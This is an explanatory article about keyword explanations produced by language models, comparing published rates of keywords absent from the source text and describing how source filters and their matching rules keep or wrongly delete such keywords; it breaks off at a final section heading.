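# Keyword Explanations from Language Models: Whether They Are Faithful and What Filtering Them Against the Source Text Shows

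## What is a keyword explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A keyword explanation is a list of words or short phrases that a language model gives as the reasons for its own prediction. Many organisations use language models as classifiers, for example to sort product reviews into positive and negative or social media posts into hateful and harmless. A request for the label can also ask for the important words, with almost no extra computation. Keyword explanations are one kind of self-explanation, the term Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* for explanations written by the same model that makes the prediction. In earlier work, a separate model or algorithm usually wrote the explanation.

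The keyword lists sometimes include words that are not in the text. A common remedy is a source filter, which deletes every listed word it cannot find there. A word that passes the filter may still have had no influence on the prediction, though a reader of the filtered list may easily assume it did.

In an invented example, a user gives a model the film review "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a superb cast and a warm ending." The user asks whether the review is positive or negative, and which words led to the answer. The model answers "positive" and lists "superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant", but "heartfelt" and "brilliant" are not in the review. The list also leaves out "Pixar", although the studio's reputation may well have influenced the answer.

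### How a model produces the list

The prompt can be very short. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave the model a customer review and asked for a label and the three words that mattered most to the decision, all on one line with the label first. The researchers, who work at American Express, had in mind businesses that pay for each call to a model and cannot see inside it. They estimate that LIME and SHAP, two established methods that test many altered copies of the input, need 100 to 1,000 calls for each classification, while a direct prompt needs one. One possible use they name is keeping auditable records of how input text drives a model's classifications, which makes sense only if the listed words really did drive those classifications.

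In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label short film reviews and explain each label with keywords. The model gave the label first in one setup (predict-then-explain) and the keywords first in the other (explain-then-predict). The researchers asked for roughly one keyword for every five words of the review, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For a review of a film "that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", the model listed "rhythms, experience, watch" in both orders. Its stated confidence was 0.8 when it gave the label first and 0.9 when it gave the keywords first.

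Explain-then-predict also appears in clinical research. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, had a small model read emergency-department interview notes, write five diagnostic clues for each patient, and then choose the two most likely of four diagnoses.

Some researchers separate the two requests. Madsen and colleagues give the model the text without a label and ask for the important words. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a label in the prompt and asks for the words that support it. To compare a model's words with those of human annotators, the paper uses the correct label, even if the model would have answered differently. The models still produce lists, so a model can evidently write reasons for a label it did not choose.

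### Why the list is new text

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes each token from everything that stands before it, including what it has just written. Huang and colleagues write this as a function *g* that turns a context into a continuation. In their notation, slightly expanded, predict-then-explain amounts to two steps:

- label = *g*(instructions, review)
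- list = *g*(instructions, review, label)

The model generates the second line in a new calculation. In the invented example, it produces "superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant" as a continuation of a text that now includes the word "positive". No step identifies which parts of the review influenced the first calculation, or compares the finished list with that calculation.

An attribution method, by contrast, gives each word of the input a score. It computes the scores from the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation), its attention weights (how heavily the model draws on each word as it processes the others), or its responses to altered inputs. Because it scores only words in the input, it cannot return "brilliant" for a review that lacks that word. The scores may still mislead, and researchers have argued for years over whether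 attention weights explain anything. Unlike keyword explanations, however, the scores are measurements taken on the model.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can introspect on its predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats Sarkar's argument that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about how it made that prediction. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model could in principle access or simulate its own classification behaviour, since the same weights produce both the label and the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also gives evidence that self-explanations carry some information, because they helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. The safer conclusion is that a keyword list may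 be right about the model, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that it is.

Under predict-then-explain, the model generates the label before it lists any keywords, so the listing cannot have influenced the label. Under explain-then-predict, the listed keywords are in the context when the model generates the label and can influence it, but this does not guarantee that they are faithful. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe a strict version of this design in which the predictor sees only the explanation and never the original text. With an ordinary prompt, the model still sees the review and can derive the label from it while ignoring the keywords. Even the strict version shows only which words the predictor received. Lyu and colleagues point out that the predictor might be responding to something as superficial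 as the number of words left.

Asking for a list of keywords can also change the prediction. Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 reviews and measured 92% accuracy when it gave only a label and a confidence, 83% when it gave the label and then the top words, and 80% when the words came first. The gap between the two orders is only three reviews, which is too small to mean much. The drop from 92% is harder to attribute to chance, but the prompts also differed in wording, so the list may not account for all of it. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt effectively changes the model. This applies even to predict-then-explain, because the prompt already includes the request for a list when the model starts writing. A company that runs its classifier with one prompt and collects keywords with another is, strictly speaking, explaining a different classifier from the one it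 runs.

### Faithful, plausible and grounded

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A keyword list is faithful if it names the words that influenced the prediction. It is plausible if people find the listed words convincing as reasons, whether or not those words had any influence.

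Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

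Showing that explanations make users more successful doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

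A keyword explanation can also be a poor account of the right answer but an accurate account of the model. Fayyaz and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences and asked how they relate. One pair was "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", which contradict each other. Human annotators marked "five" and "ten", while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, listed "children" and "playing". Those words don't explain the contradiction, which is about the number of children, but they might still accurately describe what influenced the model. Without further training, the open models in the study performed close to chance on this task, and a model that gets the relation wrong may well be reacting to the wrong words. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, point out more generally that an explanation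 of a wrong prediction can be faithful, and can help an auditor find out why the model erred.

Efforts to make explanations match human judgment can make them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined a related kind of explanation, in which the model edits the input to change its own answer. One way of prompting brought the edits closer to the evidence that people pick out but made them less faithful.

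A keyword is grounded if a reader or a program can find it in the input text. Checking this requires the text and the keyword list, but no access to the model. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses "evidence grounding" similarly. It keeps a claim about what an add-on for an AI system can do only if the claim comes with a quotation that matches the add-on's source text.

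Groundedness and influence can therefore combine in four ways. Suppose the positive label for the Pixar review came from the word "superb" and an association between Pixar and heartfelt films.

| | Reflects an influence on the label | Reflects no influence on the label |
|---|---|---|
| **In the review** | "superb" | "warm" |
| **Not in the review** | "heartfelt" | "brilliant" |

"Heartfelt" may describe something that influenced the label even though the word does not appear in the review, because models also draw on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a sentiment after someone has removed every sentiment-bearing word from the text. Under explain-then-predict, the word "heartfelt" can also influence the label directly, because the model's own explanation is in the context when it generates the label. A source filter would delete "heartfelt"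 and keep "warm", which on the same supposition had no effect on the label.

The table does not cover "Pixar", which influenced the label but was not on the list. A list can leave out influential words as well as include the wrong ones, so it is better to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend this for explanations in general. They expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and find it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

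### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different failures of an explanation. Kim and colleagues apply it to clues that contain information missing from the psychiatric note. In one case, the model translated the Korean word for "mother" as "grandmother", so its clues mentioned a grandmother. In others, it mentioned disturbed sleep in a patient with depression, which is clinically likely but was not in the note. Teofili and colleagues use the term for an explanation that sounds convincing but is not "grounded in the actual behavior" of the model that wrote it. By that definition, "warm" could be a hallucination even though it is in the review, if it did not affect the label.

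The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because "grounded" changes meaning along with "hallucination". *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) describes a system that explains the predictions of a graph neural network (GNN), a model that works on linked items instead of running text. The system deletes any item that the explanation cites but the input lacks. The paper says this keeps the explanation "grounded in the actual GNN model's predictions", but the deletion ensures only that the cited items exist in the input. From here on, a hallucinated keyword is one that is presented as coming from the input but does not appear there, and "grounded" means grounded in the text.

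### An example from content moderation

Researchers already use keyword lists in areas such as hate speech detection. *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (2024) describes a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 to list the rationales, derogatory language and swear words in a post, or to answer "non-hateful" if it finds none. A second, smaller model then uses the lists to classify the post.

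*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to Hindi and Telugu alongside English. Human annotators marked the words that made each post hateful, and the researchers compared these with the words that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and a Mistral model picked out. One Hindi comment translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotators marked the expressions for taking offence, dogs and barking. Of these, the language models picked out only the expression for dogs, although the other two are also very offensive in Hindi.

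The Hindi scores show that agreement with people's choice of words reveals little about a prediction. Llama-3.1's words overlapped with the annotators' almost as much as those of the researchers' complete system (0.426 against 0.434, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet Llama-3.1 labelled only 52% of the posts correctly, compared with 87% for the complete system. In the complete system, a separate classifier supplies the label and some of the words, and Llama-3.1 supplies the rest, so part of each list comes from a model that did not make the decision.

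Rehman and colleagues measured faithfulness for the classifiers by removing the listed words and recording how far the probability of the label fell. They could not do this for the language models' own lists because the prompts returned a label without a probability, so those lists have scores only for plausibility.

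## How often do models cite words that are not in the text, and why?

Published rates range from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted. Few of these rates are for keyword explanations in the strict sense. Most come from related tasks in which a model has to support an answer with phrases quoted from a document.

### Measured rates

The clues in the psychiatry study by Kim and colleagues come closest to keyword explanations, because the model gave them as grounds for its own diagnoses. The researchers took 200 interview notes from a Korean hospital, 50 for each of four diagnoses. They had a model with 7 billion parameters write clues from the Korean notes and again from its own English translations, then checked every clue by hand. They could not verify 301 of the 997 clues from the Korean notes (30.2%) or 134 of the 1,003 from the translations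 (13.4%). The rate was lower for the translations even though they contained about two errors per 250 words. Kim and colleagues link the gap to training data, which is mainly English for most language models.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, a study of add-ons for AI agents, reports a much lower figure. Claude Opus 4.6 read the text of each add-on and listed the capabilities it found, such as reading passwords, with a quotation for each. A program then rejected the 5.7% of claimed capabilities whose quotations it could not find in the source text. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have inferred some of the rejected capabilities correctly and only misquoted the passage.

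Strong recent models rarely misquote when the prompt tells them to copy. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 clinical questions to 14 models and told them to follow every claim with an exact quotation from a treatment guideline. Claude Opus 5 got none of its quotations wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got 1.1% wrong, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 31.0% wrong. Many organisations run their classifiers on small models to save money, however, and not every keyword prompt asks for the exact words.

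The highest rate comes from Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* They gave models 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a relevant document, and asked for the shortest passages that supported the claim. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, returned invalid output for 61.8% of the samples. Larger models generally did better, but there were exceptions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed about as often as DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss did unexpectedly badly.

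Checks sometimes miss quotations that are in the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, with 5,427,588 supporting quotations. An exact search found 90.12% of them. Many of the others came from a part of the record that the program did not search, or contained characters that the database stores in a different form.

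In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from climate papers and quoted evidence for each. The researchers required quotations to be at least 80% similar to the source text, and 7.74% fell short. Excluding evidence from tables and figures lowered this rate to 1.44%. A model may describe a table in its own words, and software that extracts text from PDFs may garble the table, so a mismatch there is weak evidence that the model invented the quotation.

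### Why the rates are not comparable

The studies differ in what they count as one case and in what they mean by "absent".

| Study | One case | What "absent" means | Share absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A clue | A human reader cannot verify the information in the note | 30.2% (Korean), 13.4% (English) |
| *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* | A claimed capability | A program cannot find the supporting quotation, ignoring case and spacing | 5.7% |
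| Zhang and colleagues | A quotation | It is not in the cited section, allowing for formatting and ellipses | 0% to 31.0% |
| Jarolím and colleagues | A claim with its document | The output is invalid, typically because a passage is not in the document | Up to 61.8% |
| *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* | A quotation | It is not an exact match for text in one part of the record | 9.9% |
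| *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* | A quotation | It is less than 80% similar to the extracted text | 7.7%, or 1.4% without tables and figures |

The definition matters most when comparing the 30.2% and 5.7% figures. If a psychiatric note says that a patient "has felt sad since spring" and the model's clue is "low mood for months", a human reader would accept the clue, but a program searching for the phrase would reject it. The 30.2% therefore consists of information that the notes do not contain, while the 5.7% mixes invented evidence with careless copying. A word-for-word search of the Korean notes would probably have rejected far more than 30.2% of the clues, because Kim and colleagues asked for clues, not quotations. The two studies also used very different models, one small enough to run on a hospital computer and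 the other among the strongest available in early 2026.

The unit of counting can change a rate just as much. Kim and colleagues asked for five clues per note. If 30.2% of clues are unverifiable and the errors are independent, the chance that a note has at least one is 1 − 0.698⁵, or about 83%. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, so the true share would be lower. Even so, the same output could have a rate of 30% per clue and a much higher rate per note. Jarolím and colleagues count per document, so their 61.8% may look worse than it is next to the other figures.

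A rate per quotation also leaves out cases in which the model quotes nothing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini attached a quotation to only about half of its claims, so the share of misquotations does not cover the other half. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) measures the share of evidence phrases that appear word for word in aviation reports, and treats this rate as undefined when a model produces no usable phrases. It also cautions that a phrase not found word for word may still be faithful in meaning.

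### Evidence in mental-health posts

Shared tasks, in which many teams build systems for the same problem and data, may provide more figures on how often models cite words that are not in the text. In two of them, systems had to find phrases that indicate suicide risk in Reddit posts. *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the CLPsych 2024 task, in which the organisers supplied the risk level and systems had to find evidence for it. In the IEEE BigData Cup 2026, systems also had to predict the risk level. Its organisers released 1,635 labelled posts by 153 users, and the evidence had to appear word for word in the post.

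The 2026 scores do not show how often systems broke that rule, because the scoring compares a system's phrases with the annotators' phrases and not with the post. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), whose system came third among 53 teams, explain in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* that two phrases match if one contains the other and the system's phrase is no more than three times as long as the annotator's. If an annotator marked "can't go on" and a system returned "can't go on any longer", the phrase would match even if "any longer" appeared nowhere in the post. An invented phrase that matches nothing is penalized the same as one that is in the post but irrelevant.

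Several teams also built systems that can only return phrases found in the post. Shelat and colleagues trained models to label each word of the post as inside or outside the evidence. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) uses a program to extract candidate phrases from the post and a language model to score them. The rate of absent phrases in these systems is zero by design, so it doesn't show how often a model would cite absent words if it were free to choose its own.

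Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, had a model write the phrases. They trained five versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, told each to copy the shortest relevant phrases exactly, and kept a phrase if at least two versions produced it. This rule removes many one-off errors, but two versions of the same model can make the same one. Individual versions scored 0.79 out of 1 for agreement with the annotators' phrases, but the score does not distinguish phrases that are not in the text from phrases that are in the text but badly chosen.

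None of these rates would include cases where a model cites words that are in the text but mistakes whom they describe. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, a related paper on depression, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) asked a model for passages in which Reddit users describe their own symptoms, and discarded any passage that was not in the post. The model still cited "they get really violent" as evidence of a user's agitation. That phrase was in the post, but it described children at a clinic where the user worked.

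### Causes of absent keywords

Models cite absent keywords for several reasons, and only in some cases does the text contain the idea behind the word. The examples in the table are invented unless it names a study for them. The first two examples refer to the review of the Pixar film with "a superb cast and a warm ending".

| Cause | Example | Is the idea in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word form | "warmth" for "warm" | Yes |
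| Paraphrase | "excellent actors" for "a superb cast" | Yes |
| Abstract description | "sarcasm" for "Two hours I'll never get back. Bravo." | Usually, but readers may disagree |
| Wrong format | Three keywords that a program reads as one | Yes |
| Translation error | "grandmother" for the Korean word for "mother" (Kim and colleagues) | No |
| Typical but unstated cue | Disturbed sleep, in a patient with depression whose note does not mention it (Kim and colleagues) | No |
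| Copying from the prompt | A list of categories that the model repeats from its instructions (*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*) | Not necessarily |

#### The idea is in the text

Models probably change word forms more often in some languages than in others. Czech and Slovak nouns take different endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a model that gives a noun in its dictionary form may cite a word that is not in the text. This could explain some of the failures that Jarolím and colleagues found, although they attribute the failures in general to models not following instructions.

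Paraphrases are harder to judge, because a small change of wording can add information. Kim and colleagues found clues that mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis or treatment when the note described only persistent symptoms. A model might use "previously diagnosed" to mean that the symptoms had lasted a long time, but to a clinician an earlier diagnosis is a separate fact about the patient.

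An abstract description such as "sarcasm" names a property of the whole passage rather than restating particular words, and people often explain classifications the same way. Whether the idea is in the text depends on how one reads it. If the writer of "Bravo" meant it sincerely, "sarcasm" is a misreading, but readers could not tell that from the wording of the list.

A program can wrongly count keywords as missing from the text if the model formats its list incorrectly. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for words separated by a vertical bar, but some models used commas. For a short biography of a surgeon, Llama-3-8B chose the same three words as the human annotators: "surgical", "training" and "MRCS", a British surgical qualification. A program that expected vertical bars would read "surgical, training, MRCS" as a single keyword and fail to find it, although all three words are in the biography.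 Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this by adapting their software to each model's output format. They also note that models sometimes return the wrong number of words, or words that are not in the input.

#### The idea is not in the text

Translation can produce keywords that are not in the source text, even when the translation is correct. An English keyword that correctly translates a Korean word does not appear in the Korean note, but its meaning does. Translating "mother" as "grandmother" is an error because it changes who the note is about. Checking the keywords against the English translation would miss this error, since the translation also contains the wrong word.

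Cues that are typical of a label but missing from the text are probably the most misleading, because an expert would expect to see them. Poor sleep, for example, is common in depression. Kim and colleagues' model wrote its clues before the diagnosis, so it cannot have added this symptom to fit a diagnosis it had already written. The rest of the note evidently suggested it. When a model gives the label first, the label can also prompt such words, like "heartfelt" in the film example.

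Words that are not in the text can come from the prompt. The researchers who studied add-ons discarded any answer that just repeated the prompt's list of capability categories, which they took as a sign that the model had not analysed the add-on. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024), an entry in the CLPsych task, used a prompt that might lead to the same mistake. It told the model to list phrases from the post "without modification", but also included a list of suicide-related words and asked for as many phrases as possible.

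Requests for a fixed number of keywords may add to the problem. In the IEEE BigData Cup, annotators marked no supporting phrase in 588 of the 1,635 posts (36%). If a prompt asks for five keywords from such a post, the model can only supply irrelevant words or invented ones. Feng and colleagues let their model answer "NONE" instead. None of these studies tested whether asking for a fixed number makes models invent more keywords, but running the same texts with and without one would be an easy test.

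## How does a source filter work, and what does it get wrong?

A source filter deletes listed keywords that it cannot find in the text. It needs only a few dozen lines of code, but deciding what counts as a match is hard. A strict rule deletes keywords that differ only slightly from the text, while a loose one keeps keywords that the text does not contain.

### The steps

A typical filter works as follows:

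1. Split the model's answer into separate keywords, and strip any bullets, numbering and quotation marks.
2. Normalise the keywords and the text in the same way, so that differences in character encoding, capital letters, spacing and punctuation do not prevent a match.
3. Look for each keyword in the text, using a matching rule.
4. Keep the keywords that match, and move the rest to a log.
5. Record the position of each match in the original text.
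6. If no keywords remain, return an empty list with the reason.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one line:

kept = { *k* in list : match(norm(*k*), norm(text)) }

This line doesn't refer to the model or its label, so the filter would return the same words if the model had answered "negative" or if a different model had written the list.

The invented review from earlier reads "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a superb cast and a warm ending", and the model's list was "superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant". A filter that looks for whole words finds "superb" at word 9 and "warm" at word 13. It deletes "heartfelt" and "brilliant", which are not in the review, leaving "superb, warm". "Pixar" is still missing, because a filter can only remove words.

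The first step is easier if the prompt specifies the output format. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) used a prompt that asks for one word, phrase or sentence per line. Separating items with line breaks is safer than using commas, because a phrase such as "slow, sad ending" contains a comma.

Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) describe normalisation in detail in *EVIGEN*. Their system, EviGen, predicts medical outcomes and supports each prediction with quotations from the patient's record. Before comparing a quotation with the record, the program converts both to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, which gives variants of the same character, such as full-width and ordinary digits, a single encoding. It then replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with one space and puts everything in lower case. Replacing line breaks matters because clinical notes run over many lines,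 while a model usually writes a quotation on one. The program also has a separate step for non-breaking spaces, which is redundant because NFKC already converts them.

NFKC does not convert curly apostrophes to straight ones. If a post contains "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the model writes it with a straight one, the filter will delete the keyword unless the program handles apostrophes separately. Too much normalisation can make the filter keep a keyword that is not in the post, because lower case makes "US" identical to "us" and deleting hyphens makes "re-sign" identical to "resign". Normalisation can also change the length of a text, so the program needs a map back to the original to record positions correctly.

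An empty list can mean that the model named no words, that the program could not read its answer, or that the filter deleted everything. Each cause calls for a different response, so the program should record which one occurred. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* excluded cases in which the model gave no rationale. That is reasonable in an experiment, but the results then cover only cases in which the model could point to part of the text. A company that classifies customer reviews cannot drop the difficult ones. It could ask the model again, but repeating the request until some words pass the filter mainly selects for lists that happen to match the text.

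### Matching rules and their errors

The table compares six common rules. The examples are invented, and those about "warm" and "plot" refer to the film review.

| Rule | Accepts a keyword if | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | It is identical to a piece of text between two spaces | "good", from "not good" | "plot", because the review has "plot," with a comma |
| Whole-word | It matches one or more complete words after normalisation | "good", from "not good" | "warmth", for "warm" |
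| Substring | Its letters appear in sequence anywhere in the text | "art", inside "heart" | "warmth", for "warm" |
| Stemmed | It shares a stem with a word in the text | "university", for "universe" | "warmth", for "warm", with some stemmers |
| Edit-distance | A small number of single-letter changes turn it into a word in the text | "harm", for "warm" | "warmth", for "warm", if the limit is one change |
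| Embedding | A model represents it as similar in meaning to a word in the text | "heartfelt", for "warm" | Rare names and misspellings |

Whole-word matching is a sensible default for English. It works less well for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, or for Korean, which attaches grammatical particles to nouns. Substring matching works better for these languages, but in English it finds many short words inside longer ones.

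Stemming cuts words down to a common root so that "endings" matches "ending", but its rules are crude. The widely used Porter stemmer has no rule for the suffix "-th", so it does not match "warmth" with "warm". It also reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so a filter that uses it would accept either word for the other.

Edit distance is most useful when the text contains spelling mistakes. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) points out that language models often correct what they copy, and describes them fixing typos, changing capital letters and even correcting factually wrong sentences. If a reviewer writes "suberb" and the model lists "superb", a strict filter deletes a keyword that the model took directly from the text. Allowing one changed letter solves this, but it also allows "harm" for "warm". Many short words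 differ by only one letter, so the number of changes allowed should depend on the length of the word.

Embedding matching compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or sentence, and text with similar meanings usually has similar embeddings. The program accepts a keyword if its similarity to some part of the text exceeds a threshold. With a low enough threshold, "heartfelt" matches "warm" and "brilliant" matches "superb", so the filter keeps the whole list from the film example. Opposites also tend to have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar sentences. A filter loose enough to match "heartfelt" with "warm" might therefore also accept "cold".

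A careless substring rule can have the same effect. Suppose the program accepts a match if either string contains the other. It would accept "warmth" for "warm", but it would also keep "heartfelt" and "brilliant", because the review contains the word "a" and both words contain that letter. A limit on relative length, like the one in the IEEE BigData Cup, would prevent such matches but still allow "grandmother" for "mother", the translation error that Kim and colleagues found in their psychiatric clues.

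*DELUCIONQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared word lookup with looser methods on a related problem. ChatGPT answered questions about a Jeep from passages of the owner's manual, and human annotators marked which answers went beyond the passages. One automatic method extracted keywords from each answer and flagged the answer if more than 20% of them were missing from the passages. The other methods compared whole sentences, by embedding or by shared words. The scores combine missed errors and false alarms, averaged over answers that went beyond the passages and answers that didn't, and 100 is perfect.

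| Method | Score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Keyword lookup | 52.8 |
| Sentence embeddings | 69.5 |
| Overlapping words | 71.1 |

Keyword lookup did especially badly at identifying the hallucinated answers, scoring 31.2 on those alone. The comparison shows that the presence or absence of individual words is weak evidence about whether a text supports a statement. In one case, ChatGPT generated an instruction to say "Hey Uconnect" to start the voice system. No such command exists, but the passages would probably contain "Uconnect", the system's name. The comparison does not show that embeddings are the best rule for keyword lists, because the task was to judge complete answers and the looser methods compared sentences.

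A program can also combine rules by looking for whole words first, then for shared stems, and recording which rule found each match. Users could then treat "warm" as a quotation and "warmth" as a probable paraphrase.

### Correct matches that mislead

Some errors remain even if every match is correct. If a review calls a film "not good" and the model lists "good", the keyword passes the filter but reverses what the reviewer wrote. Asking for phrases instead of single words would help, because the model could then list "not good". It would also help to show each keyword in its sentence, which the recorded position makes easy.

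Repeated words are another problem. In the sentence "The kind of film that makes you want to be kind", "kind" appears as word 2 and word 11, with different meanings. A filter finds both and cannot determine which one the explanation refers to. Semin and colleagues describe a remedy in which the model also outputs which occurrence it is citing, such as the second. They note that this requires counting, which the model does poorly. They also report that repeated passages are fairly rare in practical tasks, though a single word such as "good" is more likely to repeat than a long phrase.

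Some filters check the surrounding text. The study of add-ons for AI agents, *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, confirmed high-risk claims, such as access to passwords, by looking for related words nearby. Misreadings still seem to have got through. A panel of three language models reviewed a sample of the results and upheld only 64.6% of the capabilities that came from written instructions. That figure is uncertain because the panel's members disagreed widely. In a separate sample that also covered program code, two human annotators supported at least 87.7% of the findings on which both reached a decision.

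### What existing systems do

#### Quotations from patient records

EviGen uses a looser rule than whole-word matching, because its quotations are long and a single wrong character should not disqualify them. The program slides the shorter string (normally the quotation) along the longer one and compares it with each stretch of the same length. For each stretch *w*, it finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the largest number of characters that the two share in the same order. The best stretch determines the score:

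score = 100 × max over *w* of LCS(quotation, *w*) / length of quotation

A quotation passes if it scores at least 90. If it contains an ellipsis, the program scores the parts separately and uses the lowest score.

This rule works very differently for keywords and for sentences. A keyword with fewer than ten letters passes only if every letter matches, so the rule becomes a plain substring search and accepts "art" in "heart". A sentence can pass with a whole word missing. Suppose a record contains "The patient has no history of seizures" and the model quotes it as "The patient has history of seizures". Of the quotation's 35 characters, 32 match the best stretch of the record, so it scores 91 and passes, although it means the opposite. A quotation with an ellipsis in place of "no" would also pass, because both remaining parts match perfectly. The stricter filter in the study of add-ons, which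 does not allow added or missing words, would reject the version without the ellipsis.

Li and colleagues flag failed quotations instead of deleting them, so a doctor can look up the passage and decide whether the model invented the quotation or copied it badly. If the filter deleted failed quotations, the doctor would never learn that the model had produced them.

The researchers tested the system on three tasks, including predicting whether a patient would die within a year of leaving hospital. Each explanation had to contain five quotations and passed only if all five matched the notes they cited. They gave the models the full record, passages retrieved by a standard search, or passages selected by EviGen.

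| Model | Full record | Standard search | EviGen's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 18.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.6% | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9% | 34.3% | 72.9% |

The matching rule was the same throughout, so the improvement comes from what the models had to read and how EviGen prompted them to write. A model that receives a few short passages has less to search through and copies more accurately. The low figures are partly due to the requirement that all five quotations pass. If errors were independent, a pass rate of 72.6% per explanation would mean that about 94% of individual quotations passed, and a rate of 9.0% would mean about 62%. These models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, some of which make almost no errors when told to quote exactly.

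Li and colleagues suspect that the quotations that passed the filter came from the more readable notes, because medical notes are full of abbreviations and specialist terms, which are harder for models to copy. A keyword filter may have a similar bias. It is likely to keep dictionary words, but if the model has tidied up an abbreviation, slang term or misspelling, the filter is likely to delete that keyword, even if the model relied on the original wording.

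An explanation can also be inaccurate even when its quotation matches the source. In one example, the model correctly quoted a passage about a heart patient's changing weight, but its summary added "declining exercise tolerance", which was not in the quotation. String matching could not catch this addition, but a second language model, which the researchers had trained to check individual reasoning steps, flagged it as a possible hallucination.

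In EviGen, a separate predictor makes the prediction, and an attribution method selects the passages that contributed most to it. The language model only quotes and interprets those passages, so its explanations are not self-explanations in the strict sense. Any evidence that a passage influenced the prediction comes from the attribution scores, and the string match shows only that the quotation is accurate.

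#### Items in a graph

Matching is much simpler when the explanation cites numbered items. In one example from *From Nodes to Narratives*, the language model has to identify which of five neighbouring products, numbered 3, 4, 5, 10 and 12, support a graph neural network's decision to place a product under "Sports & Outdoors". If the answer cited product 7, the program would delete that citation. The program doesn't have to handle word endings or synonyms, because each number refers to one product.

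To prevent such errors, the system also presents the neighbours in small batches and tells the model to mention only those, but the model then never receives all the neighbours together. The filter checks only the product number, not what the model writes about the product. In the example, the model describes product 3 as "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band". The filter would keep that guess even if it were wrong, because product 3 exists.

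#### A language model as the filter

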